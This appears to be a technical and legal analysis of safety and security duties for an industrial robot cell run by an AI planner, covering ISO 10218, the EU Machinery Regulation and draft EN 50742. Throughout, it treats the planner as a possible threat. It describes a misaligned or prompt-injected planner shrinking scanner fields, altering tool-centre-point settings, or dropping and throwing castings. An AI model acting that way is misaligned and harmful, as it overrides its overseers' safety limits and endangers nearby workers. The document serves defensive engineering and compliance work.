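*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions of ISO 10218. According to the paper, clause 5.1.16 requires an assessment of cyber threats. If a threat may lead to a security risk, the manufacturer has to secure the interfaces and use authentication and encryption. The planner already has valid access, so the assessor can include it only in the threat assessment.

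ISO 10218 also refers readers to IEC TS 63074, according to Analog Devices' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a first-hand account by a committee member. However, part 1's normative references, which a user must apply to conform, include neither TS 63074 nor any part of IEC 62443, so a robot manufacturer can treat TS 63074 as advice.

The committee member partly explains why the clause is short. They write that it is "always controversial" whether safety standards should cover security or leave it to a separate discipline. They would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443 but consider the result good. ISO's forewords also limit the new requirements, and in part 1 the limit is "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety".

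There is a reasonable case for keeping the security clause short, because the previous edition lasted 14 years and detailed security advice from 2011 would have aged badly. But an integrator of small cells may read only the robot standard. For the planner, the pointer to TS 63074 is more useful than a longer list of access controls would have been, provided the reader follows it and doesn't stop at the word "malicious".

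ISO's *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems* (2026) is the project entry for TR 20218-3, a technical report on using ISO 10218-2. The report was still under development in 2026. The Analog Devices author expects it to expand on what they call the "limited information" on security. As a technical report, it will contain advice but no requirements.

The integrator can't cite an older national edition instead of the new one, because European standards bodies have to withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027, the month of the cell's handover. The European edition of part 1 relates its clauses to the outgoing Machinery Directive, so conformity with the Machinery Regulation needs separate work. The edition's table of these relationships doesn't list clause 5.1.16 individually.

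### Limits that hold whatever the planner commands

The best protection in these documents is "safety-related monitoring of limit values", which IEC lists in a note among the measures that can reduce the consequences of a threat. A safety function can therefore count as a response to an attack, even if its designers considered only faults.

A monitored speed limit works as follows:

1. Sensors in the joints report their positions to the safety controller, or to the safety-rated part of the robot controller.
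2. It calculates how fast the tool is moving.
3. It compares the result with the limit that applies, such as 250 mm per second when someone is in the outer field.
4. If the tool is too fast, it stops the drives.

This sequence does not use the planner's command, so the limit works equally well against a planning error, a malicious instruction in a work order and a planner pursuing its own goal. Engineers can rate the function's reliability with methods they already use.

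ISO 10218 now includes many such functions. According to Nelson Shea, Part 1 of the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new edition requires more than 20. ISO's headings include limits on speed, stopping time and stopping distance; monitored standstill; and a start interlock with reset. There are also four ways to limit where the arm can go: mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic.

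Software limits depend on settings that may look harmless. To calculate speed, the safety function needs to know the tool centre point, the reference point on the gripper whose motion it monitors. Suppose the arm swings about its base with that point set 1 metre from the axis, but the far end of a long casting is at 1.3 metres. When the reference point moves at 250 mm per second, the end of the casting moves at

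250 × 1.3 / 1.0 = 325 mm/s

The payload setting matters too, because a heavier load takes longer to stop. On some robots, an ordinary program instruction can change these values. The integrator should check whether the safety functions use the same values and, if so, keep the planner's account from changing them.

A safety controller can meet its reliability target and still protect the wrong area if the planner shrinks the scanner's field. Analog Devices reports that, after years of debate, the ISO 10218 committee replaced its default requirement for redundant hardware with a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous operation. Redundant hardware wouldn't prevent the problem either if both channels read the same altered settings.

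The scanner's signal also needs protection. Hartmann and colleagues list "masked message" among part 1's new terms. The term comes from IEC 61508-2, where the concern is that a receiver will treat an ordinary component's message as a safety message. The new rules on communication focus on "black channel" designs, in which safety devices check every message themselves instead of relying on the network between them. These checks are usually designed to catch accidental errors. A program with the protocol's details might be able to construct a valid message reporting that the field is empty, so the scanner should have its own wiring or a network that the planner can't reach.

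Mechanical limits are harder to tamper with. A steel stop on the arm's base joint keeps the arm out of the walkway, and nobody can move it over a network. The stop doesn't slow production if the work never takes the arm there. With a permanent speed limit, the planner would also gain nothing by shrinking the field, but production would be much slower. Suppose the arm travels 3 metres per casting. That takes 2 seconds at 1.5 metres per second and 12 seconds at 250 mm per second, so a tray of ten takes 100 seconds longer and the four-minute cycle grows by about 40%. The pump company will probably prefer the scanner, in which case the integrator has to protect the scanner's settings.

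### Harms that remain within the limits

Limits on the arm's speed and position say little about the thing it is carrying. An 8 kg casting moving at 250 mm per second has a kinetic energy of

½ × 8 × 0.25² = 0.25 J

If the gripper opens 1 metre above someone's foot, the casting arrives with

8 × 9.81 × 1 ≈ 78 J

That is about 300 times as much energy, and the arm can be standing still. A protective stop halts the drives but may leave the gripper free to open.

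The planner can also make the arm throw a casting. When nobody is in the outer field, the arm may move at 2 metres per second. A casting released horizontally at that speed from a height of 1 metre falls for 0.45 seconds and lands 0.9 metres away, before any bounce. The casting may therefore leave the arm's permitted space even though the arm stays inside it.

Hot and sharp workpieces show why slow movement isn't always safe. The introduction to ISO 10218-2 contrasts a small harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The standard excludes loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal, from its scope (ISO, 2025). A casting still hot from the foundry resembles the bolt, so the assessor should include it in the risk assessment. If the planner leaves the casting where the operator reaches into the crate, it can burn the operator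 even after the robot has stopped moving.

Some cells let people touch a moving arm and protect them by limiting its force. A force of 100 newtons spread over 1 square centimetre of smooth metal produces a pressure of 1 newton per square millimetre. On a 5-square-millimetre burr, the same force produces 20 newtons per square millimetre. The planner could turn the burr towards the operator without exceeding the force limit.

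| Harm within the limits | Possible protection | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Casting dropped from a stopped arm | Safety function that holds the gripper closed | It could trap a hand, so people need a manual release |
| Casting thrown at full speed | Fence, or a lower speed limit whenever the gripper holds a casting | Space or production time |
| Hot casting within reach | Temperature check before the castings enter the cell | Waiting time |
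| Sharp edge turned towards a person | Remove burrs before loading | An extra process step |
| Splash from the washing tray | Cover on the operator's side | Harder cleaning |
| Castings placed so that the operator must lift awkwardly | Fixed positions in the crate | Less freedom for the planner |
| False message that the cell is ready to enter | Lamp that the safety controller operates | Extra wiring |

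A planner that can choose from many parts and movements will always create more cases than anyone can list. The harms are easier to control in a cell that handles a few similar castings than in one that handles any part that arrives.

### Reassessment after a model update

IEC TS 63074 recommends repeating the security assessment periodically or after particular events, and Annex B covers the triggers. A note gives reasons why a safety-related control system may become more vulnerable, including changes in environment or technology, personnel turnover and greater threat intelligence. The note doesn't mention AI models, so the assessor has to decide whether replacing one counts as such a change.

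The argument against a full reassessment after each model update is that the update doesn't change the safety-related control system. If that system's limits hold whatever the planner commands, a worse planner can't weaken them. Also, if each reassessment takes five working days and the vendor updates the model every month, the pump company would spend 60 working days a year on reassessments and would soon stop doing them.

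But an update can replace the threat source itself. "Changing technology" covers this reasonably well, and personnel turnover is a close comparison, since the new model takes over the old one's account much as a new technician might take over a badge. Behaviour can change sharply between versions, as it did between Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1. That change was an improvement, but the next one may not be. If the new model writes different task programs, it also changes the robot application that the integrator validated.

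A model update should therefore trigger a reassessment, the scope of which should depend on what the protection relies on. If the assessor relied on the old model's test results or good behaviour, that evidence no longer applies and the full assessment must be repeated. If the design assumes that the planner could send any command, a half-day check may be enough, which would cut the work for monthly updates to six days a year.

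| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New model, same connections and commands | Standard tasks, protective stops per shift, and the planner's entry in the threat list |
| Planner software gains scripts or new tools | Vulnerability assessment and network tests |
| Planner gains a new type of command | Gateway rules, safety limits and remaining harms |
| Heavier, hotter or differently shaped castings | Payload, stopping distance, tool centre point and remaining harms |
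| Published incident involving the same model | Threat assumptions, and whether the incident's route exists in the cell |
| Sudden rise in protective stops | Logs and recent changes, with the planner disconnected |

The last row also helps with changes that the vendor doesn't announce, since a vendor can alter the model's hidden instructions or filters without giving it a new version number. A yearly review would catch some of these changes, and others may show up sooner in the stop counts. This work has to continue throughout the robot's service life. Markus Winter stresses the same point about cyberattacks in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by KEBA, which makes robot controls.

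The pump company can run the stored program until each check is complete.

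## Whether the planner is a "third party" under the EU Machinery Regulation

An integrator can argue about which threats IEC TS 63074 covers, but must meet the essential requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. One of them requires control systems to withstand malicious attempts "from third parties". If a misaligned planner is a third party, the integrator has a legal duty to treat it as an attacker when designing the cell. If it isn't, any such duty has to come from another clause.

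### Where the phrase appears

Two sections of Annex III deal with interference, and only one mentions third parties. Section 1.1.9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on protection against corruption, contains these duties:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or through a remote device that communicates with it, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption".
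- The machine must be able to show which installed software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or illegitimate.

None of these duties depends on who interferes or why.

The phrase "third parties" comes from section 1.2.1(a), which requires control systems to withstand "intended and unintended external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". This duty applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". Recital 25, which helps explain the law but creates no duties of its own, also refers to malicious third parties. Under the recital, manufacturers should take proportionate measures that are limited to protecting the product's safety.

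The Regulation doesn't define "third party". Elsewhere it uses the phrase for independent bodies that assess products. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025) reproduces the German text of recital 55, which calls these bodies *unabhängige Dritte* (independent third parties). *MVO und Product Compliance* (2026), a set of slides from the law firm Osborne Clarke, summarises section 1.2.1(a) as *Versuche Dritter* (attempts by third parties). In legal German, *Dritte* are normally people or organisations. All official language versions of an EU law have equal force, so the German wording doesn't help an assessor who wants the English phrase to include software.

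### The arguments for and against

The planner is part of the product the integrator sells. The integrator chose it, connected it and gave it an account on the robot controller. The planner also has no legal personality, so it seems unlikely to be a party of any kind.

A later law also counts against calling the planner a third party. Recital 37 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the EU's AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus package, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" as separate risks of AI systems. A misaligned planner fits the first better. This is only indirect evidence of what "third parties" means in the Machinery Regulation, because the recital concerns the AI Act and dates from three years later.

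The argument for calling the planner a "third party" starts with its vendor, a separate company that can replace the cloud model without asking the integrator. The Regulation gives duties for the cell to "economic operators", namely the manufacturer, its authorised representative, importers and distributors, and the vendor is none of these. If the planner's behaviour comes from training that the integrator never saw, it seems odd to attribute it to the manufacturer. EU courts also consider a law's purpose, and a person under a falling casting needs the same protection whichever company trained the model.

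But this argument shows only that the vendor is a third party, not that the planner is. The clause concerns malicious attempts, and the vendor of a misaligned planner presumably wants the cell to work. To apply the clause to the planner, a court would have to treat the software itself as the third party and then find that it acted with malice. The case against calling the planner a third party is stronger, because that reading adds a lot to one phrase.

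The operator may also be better off if the planner does not count as a "third party". The duty to withstand malicious third parties covers only reasonably foreseeable attempts. Points (b) and (c) of section 1.2.1, which require that faults in the control system's hardware or logic and errors in its logic do not lead to hazardous situations, contain no foreseeability test. A manufacturer who got the planner classified as a malicious third party could therefore argue that the attack was not reasonably foreseeable.

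The phrase "third party" doesn't fit human insiders well either. Suppose a disgruntled technician shrinks the scanner field through the remote maintenance link. If the technician works for the integrator, they are on the manufacturer's own staff and hardly a third party. If they work for the pump company, the answer depends on whether the machine's user counts as one of the first two parties. Both technicians may have the same password and do the same damage. Their access makes them both insiders, but whether either is a third party depends on which organisation they work for.

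### Built in, in the cloud, or steered from outside

Point (a) covers external influences, whether intended or unintended, "including" those from malicious third parties, so a planner could fall under it without being a third party. The assessor can therefore ask whether the planner is external to the control system, which depends on how the integrator builds the cell.

If the whole planner runs on the edge computer and the integrator sells that computer with the cell, the planner is part of the machinery. It may also be part of the control system, a term that the Regulation doesn't define. If it is, points (b) and (c) cover its faults and errors. If the control system ends at the robot controller, the planner's commands are an external influence on it and point (a) applies, so an integrator who argues that the planner is outside the control system still has a duty to meet.

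A misaligned planner that skilfully pursues the wrong aim may have no fault in the ordinary sense, although an assessor can reasonably call a plan that endangers someone an error in the control logic. The opening sentence of section 1.2.1 is a better basis for covering misalignment, because it requires manufacturers to design control systems "to prevent hazardous situations from arising" and doesn't specify a cause.

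The phrase "any remote device" in section 1.1.9 is the most useful one for the part of the planner in the vendor's cloud. The server that runs the language model is a device that communicates with the cell, although the model itself is not a device. Read literally, the clause requires a design in which a plan from the cloud can't create a hazardous situation, even if the vendor is honest and nobody has tampered with the plan.

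The text fits better with a reading that covers bad plans sent over an uncorrupted connection, because the clause mentions only a hazardous situation, while the paragraphs after it expressly mention corruption. A manufacturer could object that the section's heading, "Protection against corruption", limits the clause to connections that corrupt the machine, and the heading gives that objection some weight. The vendor might also argue that its server is part of the machine and not "another device", but that would make the duties for a built-in planner relevant again.

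The third-party wording best fits an outsider who writes a hostile sentence in a work order, because the outsider is a person, acts maliciously and has no part in making the cell. Prompt injection is also now so well known that a manufacturer would struggle to call it unforeseeable. The customer's innocent request for a release from 60 cm is still an external influence with an unintended effect. The integrator has to consider both cases, and the duty concerns the resulting hazardous situation, so a filter that catches only hostile wording isn't enough.

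### Duties that apply whatever the planner's motive

Point (d) of section 1.2.1 best fits the scanner change. It requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A later passage in the same section requires designers to prevent such changes. If a built-in planner can shrink the scanner field, the cell fails this requirement without anyone having to prove intent.

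Point (d) may not cover a cloud planner if its server isn't part of the machinery, since operators in Annex III are persons. Section 1.1.9 still protects the scanner settings as data critical for compliance, whether the remote planner changes them by mistake or on purpose.

The Regulation also addresses the dropped casting more directly than the definitions in the security standards do. Section 1.2.1 calls for particular attention to preventing any "piece held by the machinery" from falling or flying out, and section 1.3.3 requires precautions against falling or ejected objects. If a gripper opens on command a metre above someone's foot, it is more accurate to say that it lets the casting fall than that it releases it. A manufacturer might argue that any commanded opening is a release, which may be true 5 cm above a tray.

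| Event in the cell | Most useful provision | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in planner shrinks the scanner field | 1.2.1(d), on changes to settings | Hardly any |
| Cloud planner shrinks the scanner field | 1.1.9, on critical data and remote devices | Whether the server belongs to the machine |
| Planner drops a casting on the operator | 1.2.1, on held pieces, and 1.3.3 | Whether a commanded release is a fall |
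| Planner builds an unstable stack | 1.3.3, on falling objects | Whether the stack was a foreseeable hazard |
| Planner misreads an image and sends the arm into the walkway | 1.2.1(b) and (c) | Whether the planner belongs to the control system |
| Outsider's note steers the planner | 1.2.1(a) | Whether the attempt was foreseeable |
| Cloud connection fails while the arm holds a casting | 1.2.6, on lost connections | Hardly any |

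The general principles of Annex III limit these duties in two ways. A requirement applies only if the hazard exists in the conditions that the manufacturer foresees or in "foreseeable abnormal situations". If the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the design must approach it as far as possible. A manufacturer would struggle to rely on either limit here, because a mechanical stop on the arm or a firewall in front of the safety controller is ordinary engineering.

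Recital 69 gives the manufacturer a better argument, but the recital concerns how people use the machine. It limits findings of non-compliance to conditions of use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer could argue that a planner's hostile act isn't human behaviour. But an operator who walks up to change a crate is behaving lawfully and predictably, and what the planner does at that moment is the machine's behaviour. Applying the recital to every clause would also remove the duty to withstand malicious third parties, who by definition don't act lawfully.

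The evidence requirements are well suited to insider attacks. Many security logs concentrate on failed logins and other signs of a break-in, but section 1.1.9 also requires evidence of legitimate interventions. A settings change made under a technician's valid account must therefore leave a trace, even if nothing looked wrong at the time. Section 1.2.1(f) requires a tracing log of interventions and of uploaded safety software versions, for five years after the upload.

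The planner's ordinary decisions don't clearly fall under these duties, because a motion command is neither an intervention in the software nor a new version of it. The command gateway's log of requests, cell states and refusals is therefore mostly voluntary, even though investigators would need it most after an accident such as a dropped casting.

The integrator also has to decide whether the planner software is "critical for compliance". If the safety case depends on the planner's good behaviour, the planner is critical, and the integrator must protect the model, its instructions and its updates against corruption, which it can't do if they are in a vendor's cloud. If the design keeps people safe whatever the planner commands, the planner isn't critical, and the list of critical software becomes much shorter.

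### Whether a fixed model is "self-evolving"

Section 1.2.1 has extra rules for machinery that has at least partly "self-evolving" behaviour or logic and can work with varying levels of autonomy. Its control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. These rules would suit the planner well, but they may not apply to it, because developers fix the parameters of most language models before putting them into service, so the models don't learn while they work.

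Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that fixed models are also self-evolving because their behaviour emerged from training, which makes them less predictable than ordinary software. Recital 54 offers some support for this reading. It gives "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" as reasons for stricter assessment, and a fixed model can have all four. However, Intertek sells certification, so it benefits if more systems need it.

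Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), from the Austrian metalworking industry, takes the opposite position. It cites recital 55 to conclude that fully trained AI falls outside the categories that need outside assessment. The wording of the categories also supports this view. They cover self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and the word "self-evolving" would add nothing if every product of machine learning were self-evolving.

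But recital 55 excludes only software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that developers programmed just to execute certain automated functions. A fixed planner may meet the first condition but hardly meets the second, because it writes a new plan for each order. Gorenflos López, who works on technical regulation at the machinery association VDMA, says there can be many gradations between the recital's two extremes and suggests that official guidance may settle the matter. According to a German text on the website of the news service idw, many specialists want the term clarified.

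Whether a planner counts as self-evolving probably depends more on how the integrator sets it up than on the model's parameters. A planner that writes notes after each shift and reads them the next morning looks at least partially self-evolving, because its behaviour changes through experience even though its parameters stay fixed. A planner without memory, restricted to one model version and a list of tested tasks, has the strongest case for falling outside the term. Regular vendor updates are harder to classify, because the planner's behaviour changes but the vendor causes the change. Under Recital 32, manufacturers should include foreseen software updates in the risk assessment regardless of how they are classified.

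The dispute has limited consequences for this cell. An outside body must assess the self-evolving system only if it performs a safety function, and the planner performs none. That would change if the integrator later used the planner's camera to determine whether a person is near the gripper. The extra control rules don't depend on whether the system performs a safety function, so the integrator should follow them voluntarily. The gateway and the monitored limits already cover most of what those rules require.

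Whether an action goes beyond the defined task depends on how the task is worded, though. If the task is "move castings to trays", a release from 60 cm may fall within it, but not if the task includes "open the gripper only within 5 cm of the tray". Under Section 1.1.6, a self-evolving machine should, where relevant, also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. The display should take the next movement from the gateway, not from the planner.

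### Changes after delivery

A change to the planner can make somebody else the manufacturer. The Regulation calls a change a "substantial modification" if it meets three conditions. The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires either new protective equipment that alters the existing safety control system or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a change has to carry out a new conformity assessment.

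Switching to a new cloud model will seldom meet this definition, because a cell whose limits don't depend on the planner needs no new protective equipment. But suppose the pump company connects another planner to handle parts that the arm might throw, and has to add a light curtain wired into the safety controller. If the integrator neither foresaw nor planned this change, the pump company becomes responsible for the modified cell.

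The vendor could in principle end up in the same position by pushing an update. It would have a good defence if the integrator had foreseen such updates, because a foreseen change isn't a substantial modification. The integrator can therefore either list model updates as foreseen and assess their risks in advance, or exclude them in the instructions and block them technically. Accepting updates while leaving them out of the risk assessment is the worst option, because it could lead to a dispute if someone is injured.

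### The dates and the Digital Omnibus

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| March 2027 | Handover of the example cell |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in Annex III to apply |

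Some manufacturers wanted to delay the rules on interference, sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, to align them with the Cyber Resilience Act. Their position papers were discussed at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), according to draft minutes from April 2026. The Commission foresaw no delay, and a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B". EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French account of the Omnibus from August, still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date, as does RISE's webinar notice from the autumn. There is no sign of a postponement, so the integrator should plan for both sections to apply in full at handover.

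The same minutes describe a guide to the Regulation that an editorial group was still drafting and that will cover AI. The Commission confirmed that the guide will be supportive and non-binding. If it explains "self-evolving" or "third parties", market surveillance authorities will probably follow it, though courts won't have to. The experts were also reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards, and the Commission will restrict the legal effect of those that don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. EN 50742 is meant to fill the gap on protection against corruption.

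Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machines. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules that the legislators have authorised it to make. Until standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers of high-risk systems may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards.

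The planner in this cell will probably fall outside the new requirements. Under the product rules, an AI system is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs third-party conformity assessment. The planner might qualify as a safety component, because the AI Act's definition includes parts whose malfunction endangers people. But a robot cell whose AI performs no safety function isn't on the list of machinery that must have third-party assessment. The rules may therefore not cover a planner that can injure someone through ordinary commands, even though they would cover a simple AI camera in the protective stop.

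### Who counts as an attacker in the neighbouring laws

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. This wording fits a misaligned planner even less well, because the AI system is the target of the attack and the attacker must be unauthorised. The same article separately requires resilience against errors and faults within the system. If the Commission copies this structure into Annex III, the provision on errors will again be the only one that could cover the planner's own conduct.

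The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to describing an insider. It requires products to protect data, commands, programs and configuration against modification "not authorised by the user". If a planner has an account but no permission to change the scanner field, any change it makes to that field is unauthorised, whether or not the planner is a third party. Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the Act's scope as hardware and software with a direct or indirect data connection, including "certain remote data processing solutions". The cloud model can fall within that scope when the vendor sells the planner software as its own product. Whether the model counts as part of the integrator's product is less clear, because under the Act that depends on whether the manufacturer designed the remote service or took responsibility for its design.

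These design requirements start nine months after the cell's handover, but the reporting duties are already in force. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability refers to a "malicious actor", which raises the same difficulty as "third party". A severe incident does not require such an actor, so a manufacturer that finds its planner has rewritten safety settings should consider reporting it as a severe incident.

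### Industry and trade unions

Machinery makers wanted the Omnibus because they feared two sets of rules for the same product. In Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, VDMA's Hartmut Rauen calls the negotiations a last chance to avert "burdensome double regulation" and blames the AI Act for delaying the use of industrial AI. His complaint is reasonable for a small integrator, which without the Omnibus would have to reconcile two risk assessments for one safety camera.

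Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, make the trade-union case against the change. They object to a two-year gap before the new requirements take effect, and argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They give the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show the driver or a safety representative why. They want responsibility to stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology.

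"Limbo" is too strong a word for the parts of Annex III that already cover faults, altered settings and falling objects, since these apply from January 2027 whatever the Commission adds later. The objection about records is harder to answer. Even for self-evolving machines, the Regulation requires records of decision-making only from software-based safety systems. These records must be kept for one year, and only so that an authority can check conformity. If the planner opens the gripper and a casting injures an operator, that clause gives the operator no right to find out why it opened. The pump company can ask the integrator for a gateway log in the purchase contract, which can also allow the workers' safety representative to read it.

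## Grading the protection of safety functions under EN 50742

Under EN 50742, an assessor gives each safety function a grade, the SRSL, and chooses measures to match. Unlike the security levels in IEC 62443, this grade depends partly on how much access an attacker has, which makes it more useful for assessing a planner that is already inside the cell.

### Where the standard stands

The public inquiry on EN 50742 closed on 27 February 2026. Minutes of the European Commission's April meeting give October 2026 as the target for publication and mention efforts to have the standard cited in the Official Journal before January 2027. On 5 October, IBF Solutions still listed the final draft, FprEN 50742:2026, as undergoing its final vote. The integrator should check the Official Journal before the handover in March 2027, because publication without citation creates no presumption of conformity.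 The clauses discussed here come from the public draft of December 2025, and the final text may differ.

A late citation could affect the cell's suppliers more than its integrator. The Commission expects some manufacturers of products on the Regulation's list of higher-risk machinery to need a notified body (an officially recognised outside assessor) if they can't fully apply a harmonised standard on these points. The cell isn't on that list, but logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people are, so the safety controller and the scanner could arrive late.

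### Whether the planner's acts count as corruption

CENELEC's December 2023 project record, *prEN 50742*, included "malicious third-party actions" in its scope. Two years later, CENELEC had dropped third parties from the scope, which now covers "accidental and intentional (including malicious) corruption". An assessor can therefore use the draft without deciding whether an AI planner is a third party.

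IBF Solutions describes the aim more narrowly, as protection against "external unauthorised interference". That reading would exclude a planner that uses a valid account from inside the machine. CENELEC's definition of corruption in the draft is wider, covering "accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data" that could lead to a hazardous situation. If the planner shrinks the scanner field, the change is corruption whether it was made by mistake or to finish a tray on time.

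The dropped casting doesn't fit this definition, because opening the gripper modifies no data. One sentence in clause 4.2 seems to cover the drop, since it forbids designs that allow "hazardous situations via connections" and the clause includes cloud services among the connections. But the grades and their measures apply only to safety functions, so they cover the gripper only if the integrator has made keeping it closed a safety function.

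The draft also rests on the principle that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards". CENELEC reasons that the manufacturer has already found every hazard in the ordinary risk assessment under ISO 12100, so an attack can only defeat the protection against it. This holds for the planner only if that assessment was complete. An unstable stack of castings is a familiar falling-object hazard, but if the assessment didn't consider that the planner might build one, there is no safety function to grade. An assessor who finds such a case while studying the planner should correct the risk assessment.

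### The procedure

The assessor starts by listing what the safety function depends on. IBF Solutions names safety-relevant software, the communication between sensors and actuators, and every physical or digital interface. For the cell's monitored speed limit, the list includes the 250 mm per second value, the scanner's outer field, the tool centre point, the joint-position signals and the safety controller's software. CENELEC counts any link that can carry information as a connection, including single wires and indirect links, so the list also includes the route from the planner through the robot controller to the safety controller.

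The next step is to rate the attack potential. CENELEC treats it as a function of several inputs:

AP = f(AC, WoO, EL)

AC is the attacker's capability, WoO is the window of opportunity and EL is the machine's exposure level. Pilz's training course outline, *prEN 50742*, lists the same inputs but has grades from 0 to 4 rather than the draft's 0 to 3.

CENELEC rules that the likelihood of being a target "shall not be relevant" to the rating, so the assessor estimates only whether an attempt would succeed. The assessor therefore does not consider how likely a misaligned planner is to attack the pump factory, just as they would not for a criminal gang.

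The assessor then combines the attack potential with the severity of the injury to get the grade.

| Grade | Attack potential | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | None, because the safety system is completely isolated | None |
| SRSL1 | Low | Authenticate people, devices and software; require authorization for changes; verify settings at startup; check inputs against limits |
| SRSL2 | Moderate | Also verify settings periodically, check the format and meaning of inputs, and verify where safety software came from at installation |
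| SRSL3 | Significant or critical | Also identify each user and program uniquely, give each specific privileges, use cryptographic checks and secure boot, and check inputs in context |

If the injury would be reversible, a moderate attack potential may need only SRSL1, and a significant one only SRSL2.

Before applying these measures to mitigate the vulnerability, the designer must try to eliminate it, for instance by removing an unnecessary interface. The instructions then cover whatever remains, so that the machine's user can compensate for it.

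The designer also describes the "security context", the protection the machine's surroundings provide, which can reduce the threats the assessor has to consider. Like the "security environment" in TR 63069, it offers no protection against a planner inside the machine. Describing the cell's network as "trusted" would remove the planner from the assessment without anyone having decided to do so.

### The speed limit, worked twice

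Suppose the planner has its own zone, but the integrator hasn't yet added the command gateway. Technicians open the maintenance link for about two hours a month. The one remaining weakness is that the safety controller takes the tool centre point from the robot controller, where the planner can change it and so defeat the speed limit.

The scores below are illustrative and don't come from the standard's tables. Each input is scored from 1 to 3, and the scores are added to give a total. A total of 3 or 4 means a low attack potential, 5 or 6 moderate, 7 or 8 significant, and 9 critical.

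| Input | Outside attackers only | Planner as an attacker with permanent access |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure level | 2: remote access, but only on request | 2: the same machine and connections |
| Attacker capability | 2: experienced criminals | 3: expert with computers |
| Window of opportunity | 1: two hours a month | 3: whenever the cell runs |
| Total | 5, moderate | 8, significant |
| Injury | Irreversible | Irreversible |
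| Grade | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |

The difference in grade comes from the window of opportunity. In a month of 20 eight-hour shifts, the planner has 160 hours of access, 80 times the outsiders' two hours. With only the outsiders' skills, the planner would still total 7 and be graded SRSL3. An outsider with the planner's skills but only two hours a month would total 6 and stay at SRSL2. A different way of combining the inputs could change this result, so the assessor should repeat the comparison with the tables in the final standard.

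Someone who rejects the idea of a misaligned planner should still arrive at SRSL3, because an outsider who hijacks the planner through an order note gains its permanent access as well as its skills. The first column is therefore complete only if the outsiders cannot steer the planner.

In the cell's first design, the planner might have made no difference to the grade. If the maintenance link stayed open all the time, exposure and the window would both be 3 for outsiders, so they would score 8 even without the planner. In any case, the draft suggests SRSL3 for connections to untrusted networks such as the internet. Counting the planner as an attacker matters most in a cell that is otherwise well protected, because there the planner has far more access than anyone else.

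The integrator can also bring the grade back down. If the safety controller stores its own tool centre point and accepts no replacement from the robot controller, the planner loses its permanent route to the speed limit. It might still steal a technician's credentials during a maintenance session, so its window falls to 1, its total to 6 and the grade to SRSL2. An assessor who scored the planner's access to the robot controller instead of the speed limit would miss this improvement and might pay for measures the cell no longer needs.

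If the weakness remains, the higher grade helps less than its description suggests. The draft treats a change to safety variables or calibration data as an intervention, which requires authorization from SRSL1 upward. Denying the planner that authorization therefore stops the attack at SRSL1, the lowest of the three protected grades. The cryptographic measures at SRSL3 reject modified or replayed messages, but a planner with a valid account sends genuine ones. Input checking is more promising. A simple range check might accept any tool centre point between 0.8 and 1.5 metres from the base axis, whereas a context-aware check could reject 1 metre when the far end of the casting in the gripper is at 1.3 metres.

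### What the annexes leave to the assessor

Annex C, on threat modelling, fills 37 of the draft's 67 pages. According to IBF Solutions, its worked examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, chosen to show how a machine's surroundings and access options affect the protection it needs. Someone who wants to interfere with the crane's radio signal has to bring equipment within range and leave before anyone notices, so "window of opportunity" has an obvious meaning. Its meaning is less obvious for a planner in a robot cell, which never has to arrive or leave.

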